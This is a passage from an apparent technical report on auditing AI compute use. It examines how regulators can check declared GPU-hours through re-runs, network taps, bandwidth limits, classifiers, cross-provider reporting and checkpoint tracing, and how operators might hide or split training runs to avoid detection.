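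*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to re-run smaller pieces. The auditor selects a block, meaning certain layers of the model over certain training steps. A trusted execution environment first checks that the stored data matches the committed hashes, then re-runs only that block. Each challenge therefore takes less compute, but the operator has to commit to the intermediate results at the edges of every block.

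Nguyen and colleagues report a much higher total, 1.5 to 2.3 times what it takes to train the model again. Most of it comes from the verifier's complete reference run, which nobody would do for a frontier model. Their spot-checks took less than 1.5 seconds per submission.

### Work that passes the re-run but didn't fill the hours

Suppose the operator records that the 512 nodes running the hidden jobs were serving users. It can't invent the traffic, since the auditor already has its hashes, but it can attribute to those nodes some of the answers that other nodes generated. Every answer would then pass its re-run.

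To detect this, the auditor has to check that the operator hasn't claimed any traffic twice, and then estimate how many GPU-hours the traffic required. The facility can measure how fast the serving program runs, but honest operators keep spare capacity for busy periods. In the example, the hidden jobs used only 5% of the reservation, which the auditor could easily mistake for spare capacity.

Baker and colleagues describe other ways to inflate declared work. An operator could run a job once and submit it twice, or add calculations it never performed to the program. They suggest searching for near-duplicates and inspecting the code for useless operations, and consider the second problem harder.

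The declared training could be fake as well. A program might copy finished weights out of its "training data" instead of calculating them, and a re-run would produce the same weights. An operator could also join parts of two unrelated runs. The only inconsistency would be where they meet, and random sampling would probably miss it. Baker and colleagues recommend running tests that need little compute on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights and checking that the model has memorised the data it has just trained on. They also suggest random starting weights and a random data order that the auditor can verify. These defences have had limited testing, and the random order doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its data as it trains.

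### Taps inside the cluster

A network tap, a device that copies traffic between nodes, could expose hidden training more directly. If the log listed 512 nodes as serving separate users but they exchanged large amounts of data at every step, the auditor would have strong evidence that the log was false. Baker and colleagues propose that taps record random samples of this traffic, including the programs sent to the GPUs, and that a trusted facility re-run some of the samples.

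At 100 gigabytes a second per node, 512 nodes produce 51 terabytes a second, so the taps can keep only a small fraction of the data. Connections inside a node, such as NVLink, are faster still and harder to reach. According to *The Life of a Token* (2026), standard tools can often capture Ethernet traffic between nodes, but NVLink traffic is hard to inspect without special hardware.

Nobody yet knows how to prove from these samples that a cluster ran only the declared code, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem. Encryption between GPUs makes this harder because the operator then has to give its keys to the trusted facility, so network taps don't combine easily with confidential computing.

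### Limiting bandwidth instead of inspecting it

Training across many nodes needs far more communication than serving users. Scher and Thiergart suggested using this difference to prevent large training runs. In their example, a group of 128 chips has fast connections internally and a slow connection to everything else, which could carry text but not training updates.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a vendor's design brief, extends the idea by proposing to divide a data centre into pods of 72 GPUs and limit each pod to one gigabit per second in each direction. A router would send every user request to a random pod, so pods couldn't easily pass intermediate results to each other. The auditor wouldn't need access to weights or user data, and nobody would have to re-run any work.

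Lucid Computing estimates that training a model with 60 trillion parameters, about ten times its estimate of the current frontier, would take at least 350 times as many GPU-hours under these limits. Such a model needs the memory of at least 36 pods during training if it uses only the GPUs' fast memory, so the pods would have to exchange data constantly. The estimate may be unreliable because an AI system wrote the appendix it comes from, and the same appendix elsewhere claims only a factor of at least 100. The factor could fall to about 25 if the operator could choose which pods share a router. Lucid Computing hasn't yet built the system or tested it against attacks.

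The bandwidth limits would do little about the example tenant. A 70-billion-parameter model fits easily into one pod, and Lucid Computing does not claim that the limits prevent training within a pod. At the speed it assumes for a pod of newer GB200 chips, five pods could perform 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Its own figures suggest that these pods could work together efficiently despite the limits, although it argues otherwise. Each pod could train a copy of the model for 500 steps, which would take about 50 minutes, and then exchange 70 gigabytes of compressed updates in about nine minutes. Bandwidth limits are therefore better suited to a treaty against models much larger than today's than to a check on a fixed FLOP threshold.

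They also remove much of the benefit of late binding. A pod can't run web searches or other tools itself, and it can't join a large training job the following week. The example tenant would have to decide in advance which nodes may train, and an inspector would have to supervise every change.

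## Reconciling the declaration with the records across slots, accounts and providers

Each check covers only some of a tenant's hours, or tests only one claim about them, so an auditor has to combine the results. In the test that Scher and Thiergart propose, the auditor subtracts the hours that the evidence accounts for from the metered hours, then asks whether a reportable run could fit in the remaining hours.

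### Subtracting the verified hours

Suppose the audit of the example cluster produces the account below. The tenant has lost the Ray logs for five long Slurm jobs, so nobody can tell which payloads ran inside them.

| Declared use | GPU-hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training the declared model | 5.31 million | Assignment records, attested payload hashes and linked checkpoints |
| Serving users | 25.20 million | An approved serving program, power readings and re-run samples |
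| Logged experiments | 3.04 million | Assignment records and re-run samples |
| Experiments in five Ray clusters | 1.84 million | Slurm job numbers only |
| Total | 35.39 million | The provider's invoice |

The 1.84 million unexplained hours exceed the margin of 1.71 million, so the auditor can't rule out that the declared model passed the EU threshold. If the tenant finds the logs for one of the five clusters, the unexplained hours fall to 1.47 million, which is below the margin.

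That margin assumes 40% utilisation. At 50%, 1.37 million hidden hours would be enough to cross the threshold. If the tenant used FP8 and reached 40% of its higher peak throughput, 0.86 million would be enough. The auditor should therefore state the assumed utilisation and number format next to the conclusion.

The calculation also assumes that the hidden work continued the declared model. A second model trained from scratch would need 7.0 million hours at 40% utilisation, and the five Ray clusters could supply only about a quarter of that. So an auditor can often rule out a separate notifiable model while still being unsure about the declared one.

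The verified hours are also uncertain, because a sample only limits the share of false records. Suppose the tenant recovers four of the five Ray logs, which leaves 0.37 million hours unexplained. False records would then have to cover another 1.34 million hours, or 4.5% of the serving and experiments, to use up the margin. The auditor can exclude this with 95% confidence if 65 randomly chosen GPU-hours all pass their re-runs. For the FP8 margin, 181 GPU-hours must pass. These sample sizes are enough only if false records always fail their re-runs, but a false record can pass if the tenant credits a node with work that another node did.

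### How many hours a workload explains

A re-run can confirm that the tenant trained the declared model, but not that the training took 5.31 million hours. The tenant could have finished early and used the remaining time for something else. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to decide how much of a cluster's time a verified workload accounts for.

One is to assume that the tenant worked efficiently:

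hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

The auditor assumes a high utilisation so that the tenant can't free up hours for hidden work by running more efficiently than expected. At 50%, the example tenant's 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP account for 4.25 million hours, leaving 1.06 million unexplained even if the tenant honestly ran at 40%. At 60%, the unexplained part grows to 1.77 million hours, more than enough to cross the threshold, so an honest tenant would fail the audit. Baker and colleagues suggest using the best utilisation achievable in practice, and perhaps helping the tenant to reach it.

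The auditor can also compare operations instead of hours, by estimating from power and other readings how many operations the chips performed and then allowing a fixed ratio for recomputation. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, an operator declares 10^25 FLOP, but its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 because of recomputation. An auditor who allowed for none would mistake the difference for hidden work. A rule could cap the ratio in advance, but banning recomputation altogether would make training much less efficient. The comparison is easier for inference, which normally repeats no operations.

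Finally, the auditor can count the hours in which the chips' power or traffic matched the pattern of the verified workload, which doesn't require an estimate of utilisation. But a tenant might be able to fit the work into fewer hours and keep the pattern. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to assess whether that is possible.

The subtraction is simpler if the tenant can show that its chips could not have joined a large run, for example because of bandwidth limits. Scher and Thiergart point out that the efficiency of the declared work then doesn't matter.

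### What classifier errors do to the sum

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier labelled 3.06% of other work as training. This error rate would produce 0.92 million hours of apparent training, more than half the margin, from the 30.1 million hours that the example tenant declared as other work, even if the tenant had hidden nothing. An auditor who reported these hours as undeclared training would falsely accuse every honest tenant of this size.

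The auditor should instead compare the flagged hours with the expected errors. Let T be the hours declared as other work, f the false-positive rate and d the share of real training that the classifier detects. Then

hidden training = (flagged hours − f × T) / (d − f).

Suppose the classifier flags 2.0 million hours and detects 99% of training. The formula gives 1.13 million hidden hours, which is below the margin. The 3.06% false-positive rate comes from the researchers' test workloads and could be different for this tenant's jobs. At 2% the estimate rises to 1.44 million hours, and at 5% it falls to 0.53 million. Disguise adds more uncertainty. If the classifier caught only 43% of the hidden training, as it did for the hardest disguise, a tenant that hid the full 1.71 million hours would produce about 1.6 million flagged hours.

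A total with this much uncertainty can justify a closer look but not a finding of undeclared training. Where the flagged hours occur is more informative, because isolated flags matter less than flags on thousands of GPUs that appear to be training together. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high for reporting customers to a regulator, and recommend follow-up when the classifier isn't confident.

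### Detecting compute structuring

Compute structuring takes its name from banking, where structuring means splitting a large payment into several small ones that the bank doesn't have to report. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) considers three forms. A developer can divide a training run into consecutive parts and carry the weights from one to the next. It can run parts of the run at the same time across several accounts or providers. Or it can disguise the training as other work.

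Their method rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training.
- Providers can record key measurements for every workload that a customer submits.
- Providers can establish who their customers are.
- Providers may report large workloads to one another or to a central body.
- Developers want to finish training within about 18 months. If evading the rules takes three years or more, Seferis and Fist consider the method successful, because the frontier will have moved on.

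Late binding undermines the assumption about measurements, because the customer doesn't submit its individual workloads to the provider.

The first algorithm classifies a single workload:

1. It looks up the customer and the declared purpose.
2. If the customer declared training, it returns "training" and stops.
3. Otherwise, it calculates how many operations the hardware could perform in the given time, the rate per second, and the bandwidth between nodes.
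4. It compares these with three thresholds, called C, R and B. If all three values reach their thresholds, it returns "training".
5. If only one or two do, it returns "potentially training".
6. If none does, it returns "non-training".

Seferis and Fist set C well below the legal limit because several small workloads may belong to one large run. They suggest a C of 10^24 for a limit of 10^26 operations. B should correspond to the fastest connections between GPUs. R should be low enough that training a frontier model at that rate would take at least three to four years. Three years is about 9.5 × 10^7 seconds, so R for 10^26 operations is 1.1 × 10^18 operations per second. About 2,700 H100s reach that rate at 40% utilisation.

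The example reservation exceeds every threshold. At 40% utilisation it could deliver 5.0 × 10^25 operations at 6.5 × 10^18 per second, and its nodes have a fast network. Based on the thresholds alone, the algorithm would return "training" whether the tenant had trained one model, trained fifty or only served users. In this case it would not reach the thresholds, because the tenant declared part of the reservation as training. If the provider entered the measured traffic instead of the network's capacity, a tenant that only served users might stay below the threshold B. The algorithm would then return "potentially training", which leads to the same further checks.

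The algorithm is more useful on assignment records. Training job 48213 ran at 1.6 × 10^18 operations per second, so it would count as potential training even if the tenant had declared it as something else. A two-hour experiment on one node stays far below C and R and needs no network between nodes, so it counts as non-training. But unless the provider runs the scheduler, these records come from the tenant. Seferis and Fist write that most of what their method needs is already in place, which is true of reservations but not of payloads assigned later.

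### Adding workloads together

The second algorithm looks for workloads that could be parts of one run:

1. It takes all of a customer's workloads and finds the earliest start and the latest end.
2. For every interval between those times, it collects the workloads that could be training.
3. It forms every possible group of workloads that ran one after another, and adds up their compute and their durations.
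4. If a group's total reaches the legal limit, or its rate reaches R, the algorithm marks the customer for inspection.
5. It repeats the test for groups that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, called D.
6. It repeats the test once more for groups that combine consecutive and simultaneous workloads.

The result can depend on whether the auditor includes the gaps between jobs when measuring duration. The example tenant's 18 declared training jobs ran for a total of 54 days over a 90-day period. Their average rate is 1.6 × 10^18 operations per second over the 54 days, which is above R, but 9.7 × 10^17 over the full 90 days, which is just below it. Seferis and Fist argue that splitting a run makes no difference because the algorithm monitors the rate. This holds only if the auditor leaves out the gaps, since otherwise a tenant could pass by pausing between jobs.

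For the EU's 10^25 threshold, R falls to 1.1 × 10^17, equivalent to about 270 H100s. Because the rate test ignores how long a workload lasts, a one-hour test on 34 eight-GPU nodes would trigger an inspection. Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because so few companies can afford frontier training. Their reasoning is weaker for 10^25, because a cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach it in under ten months and probably far more than ten providers have a cluster of that size.

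Trying every group is also impractical for a tenant with thousands of jobs, since just 20 jobs can form over a million groups. An auditor with good records could instead group jobs that pass weights to one another.

### Whether disguise can only add compute

Seferis and Fist argue that a tenant can't get below the thresholds by disguising its work, because adding fake activity to a training run never reduces the compute, the rate or the bandwidth that training needs.

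The evidence on compute supports them. The strongest disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tested needed 93–267% more compute in small-scale training, so the example tenant would have to hide 3.3–6.3 million GPU-hours to get 1.7 million GPU-hours' worth of training. Better algorithms can reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, by about a factor of three a year according to estimates that Seferis and Fist cite. That affects where regulators should set the threshold, but not how well a disguise works.

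The claim about the rate is too strong, since a tenant can always use fewer chips for longer. The method relies here on its assumption about deadlines: a tenant that stays below R needs more than three years to reach the legal limit. The claim about bandwidth is also too strong, because some training methods need far less communication than others.

Rahman and Tajdari object that the whole approach fails if tenants can fool each provider's workload classifier. The objection doesn't apply to the thresholds themselves, which depend on a workload's size and don't try to recognise training. But the thresholds also flag every large honest workload, so an inspector has to tell the honest workloads from the dishonest ones. When jobs are assigned late, the inspector starts with the whole reservation and may well need the classifier that the tenant has fooled.

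### Training with little communication

*Agora* (2026) explains that clusters training one model together normally exchange data at every step, because all copies of the model must hold identical weights. For the example tenant's model, each exchange would transfer about 140 gigabytes, so a million steps would transfer about 140 petabytes. Seferis and Fist derive D from this kind of calculation, then lower it by a few orders of magnitude for safety.

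Seferis and Fist concede that the algorithm would fail if separate clusters could train with almost no communication. For example, a developer could train the experts in a mixture-of-experts model independently and then combine them. When they wrote, researchers had reduced communication about 500-fold, but only on four servers and for models with up to a billion parameters. Seferis and Fist thought that even a thousandfold reduction would leave enough traffic to detect, and that its regular timing would reveal it. They also thought the technique might not work for frontier models.

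Distributed training has since been used for larger models. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports on a 72-billion-parameter model that volunteers trained over ordinary internet connections, compared with 10 billion and 40 billion for two earlier projects. The model performed about as well as older, centrally trained models of similar size, such as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. The example tenant's model, with 70 billion parameters, would therefore no longer be too large to train this way. But the project doesn't prove that a notifiable run could be done this way, because compute also depends on the number of training tokens, and a model of this size would need about 23 trillion to reach 10^25 FLOP.

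Methods closer to the exception conceded above have reduced communication much less. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes mixture-of-experts models with 2–9 billion parameters, where each machine updates only part of the model. This reduced communication by up to a third compared with earlier decentralised methods. In *SPICE* (2026), each machine sends only a selection of its weights, but to more partners, which improves training when bandwidth is scarce. Researchers are still reducing the traffic, but none of these projects eliminates it.

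A provider is less certain to notice the remaining traffic than Seferis and Fist suggest. They expect a training run to exchange no data with the outside world, but on a cluster with late-assigned jobs, training and serving may share the same connection. The remaining traffic, a thousandth of 140 petabytes, is 140 terabytes. By the pessimistic estimate in the network-capture section, the example cluster sends about 51 petabytes in 90 days, mostly to users, so the exchange would add only 0.3%. To notice it, the provider would have to look at traffic with particular other clusters rather than the total. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) also suggests monitoring data volumes and internet addresses, but says this would probably be difficult unless providers share information.

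Payments also leave a record. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that secretly developing a model like Llama 3.1 405B on distributed hardware would cost about $441 million under one proposed set of restrictions, and recommends auditing the purchases of suspected organisations. Renting is much cheaper. At the $2 per H100-hour that Baker and colleagues assume, the 7.0 million hours for a 10^25 run cost about $14 million. An accountant examining a developer's books could still find a sum that large.

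Ansari presents the most sceptical view, Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require controlling all such computing. This objection is serious when people train on scattered chips they own. It is weaker when a tenant rents the chips, because every provider has an invoice and the remaining problem is to bring the invoices together.

### Totals across providers

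If the example tenant also used 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP at a second provider and 1.2 × 10^24 at a third, the total with its declared training would be 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. This is just over the EU threshold, but no single provider would have hosted enough declared training to reach it.

If providers reported only suspected violations, as Heim and colleagues suggest, none of the three would have a reason to report this customer. Somebody could add up the customer's compute across providers only if each provider routinely reported every customer above some lower limit. With Seferis and Fist's limit of 10^24 operations, all three contracts would appear in the reports. That is about 0.7 million GPU-hours, or $1.4 million, so providers would not have to report small customers. A limit of 10^23 would be harder to evade but would include anyone who spent about $140,000 or more.

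Heim and colleagues also argue that a suitable threshold can discourage structuring. If the threshold is just above the compute used for the largest existing models, and the next generation needs ten times as much, a developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough capacity. The EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP doesn't offer this protection because many models already exceed it, and a developer training a model slightly above it would need only two providers.

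A useful report would list the customer's identifier, the period, the chip-hours, the highest rate of computing and any other cluster with which the customer exchanged a lot of data. Providers could replace the customer's name with a pseudonym, but every provider has to use the same one. A company's name would be easy to guess from a plain hash, so a central body could assign the identifiers instead, after checking which subsidiaries belong to the same owner.

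The legal obstacles may be greater than the technical ones. Heim and colleagues warn that sharing customer data could raise antitrust concerns, since the providers compete. If providers reported to a central body, competitors wouldn't see the data, but the reports might still have to cross borders. The European Court of Justice has struck down two arrangements for transferring personal data from the EU to the US. Heim and colleagues suggest that US providers could report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, perhaps on condition that it shares some information with the US.

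### Following a model through its checkpoints

The cross-provider total is still only an upper limit, since the tenant may have trained three unrelated models. To find out, the auditor can trace a model back through its checkpoints:

1. Take the hash of the finished model and find the job that saved it.
2. Note that job's countable FLOP and the hash of the checkpoint it loaded.
3. Find the job that saved this earlier checkpoint, at any of the providers.
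4. Continue until a job started from random weights or from somebody else's model.
5. Add the jobs that generated private training data, and count each job only once.

In the example, job 48213 loaded checkpoint 71b0…4c44 and saved c2d9…880e, so the next training job should have loaded c2d9…880e. The 18 jobs at the main provider used a total of 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If a job at the second provider loaded the last checkpoint those jobs saved, its compute counts toward the same model. If the third provider's jobs continue the chain of checkpoints, the model's total compute is over the threshold.

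Scher and Thiergart recommend that data centres keep a registry of training transcripts, which would contain everything needed to repeat a run. They would allow access to the registry only inside a facility that both sides trust.

A chain can break for innocent reasons. Saving the weights in a different file format or with fewer bits per number changes the hash, even without any training. The auditor can ask for the conversion program, repeat the conversion and check that the new hash matches. A tenant may also go back several checkpoints after a crash, leaving some that no later job loads.

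A missing match therefore proves little. A dishonest tenant can prevent a match by changing a single weight, then claim that the next job started from scratch. The trusted facility can test this claim by re-running the start of the job from its declared random seed. It could also compare the two models' weights, which would probably reveal a common origin unless later training had changed them a lot.

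### From a discrepancy to a finding

Most discrepancies will have an innocent cause, and the auditor should first ask the tenant about them. Baker and colleagues describe a series of stronger responses. The auditor can investigate the suspicious slots more closely, for example by sampling more of their hours. If that doesn't settle the matter, the tenant's employees or the auditor could inspect the code. In an extreme case, the auditor could demand that the cluster be shut down during the investigation. Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties for ambiguous violations, so that a tenant can't build up a large violation from many small ones.

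If several sites may be training together, inspectors should coordinate their visits. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* points out that some distributed training methods can continue when one site drops out.

The table gives the strongest finding that an auditor could sign if the follow-up doesn't reveal an innocent cause.

| Discrepancy | Innocent causes | Follow-up | Strongest finding |
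|---|---|---|---|
| Billed hours have no assignment record | Idle nodes, restarts, lost logs | Check power readings and ask for backup logs | These hours are unexplained, and at the stated utilisation they could hold a reportable run |
| Declared hours exceed billed hours | Two payloads shared a GPU | Match both payloads to the slot | The declared hours are inconsistent with the invoice |
| The chips performed more operations than the tenant declared | Recomputation, repeated work after a crash, a wrong assumption about number format | Re-run a sample with the original settings and measure it | Known causes don't account for this many operations |
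| Nodes declared as serving users show a training pattern | Classifier error, permitted fine-tuning, small experiments | Check how many GPUs were involved and re-run their declared work | The readings contradict the record for these slots |
| A re-run doesn't reproduce the declared result | Rounding, missing seeds, a hardware fault | Repeat it with the same software and order of operations | The declared program and inputs did not produce this result |
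| The attested hash differs from the declared one | A late correction to the code, an entry that covers only the launcher | Review both programs | The slot loaded a program that the tenant did not declare |
| A job loaded a checkpoint that no declared job saved | File conversion, public weights, earlier work at another provider | Repeat the conversion or ask the other provider | The model's history is incomplete, and its declared total may be too low |
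| Two clusters regularly exchange large amounts of data | Backups, copies of datasets, updates to a deployed model | Compare the timing with training steps and trace the checkpoints | The clusters exchanged enough data to train one model together |
| Amounts at several providers add up to more than the threshold | Separate models, serving users | Link the jobs through their checkpoints | If the hashes link the jobs, one model exceeded the threshold; otherwise, the tenant had enough compute for such a model |
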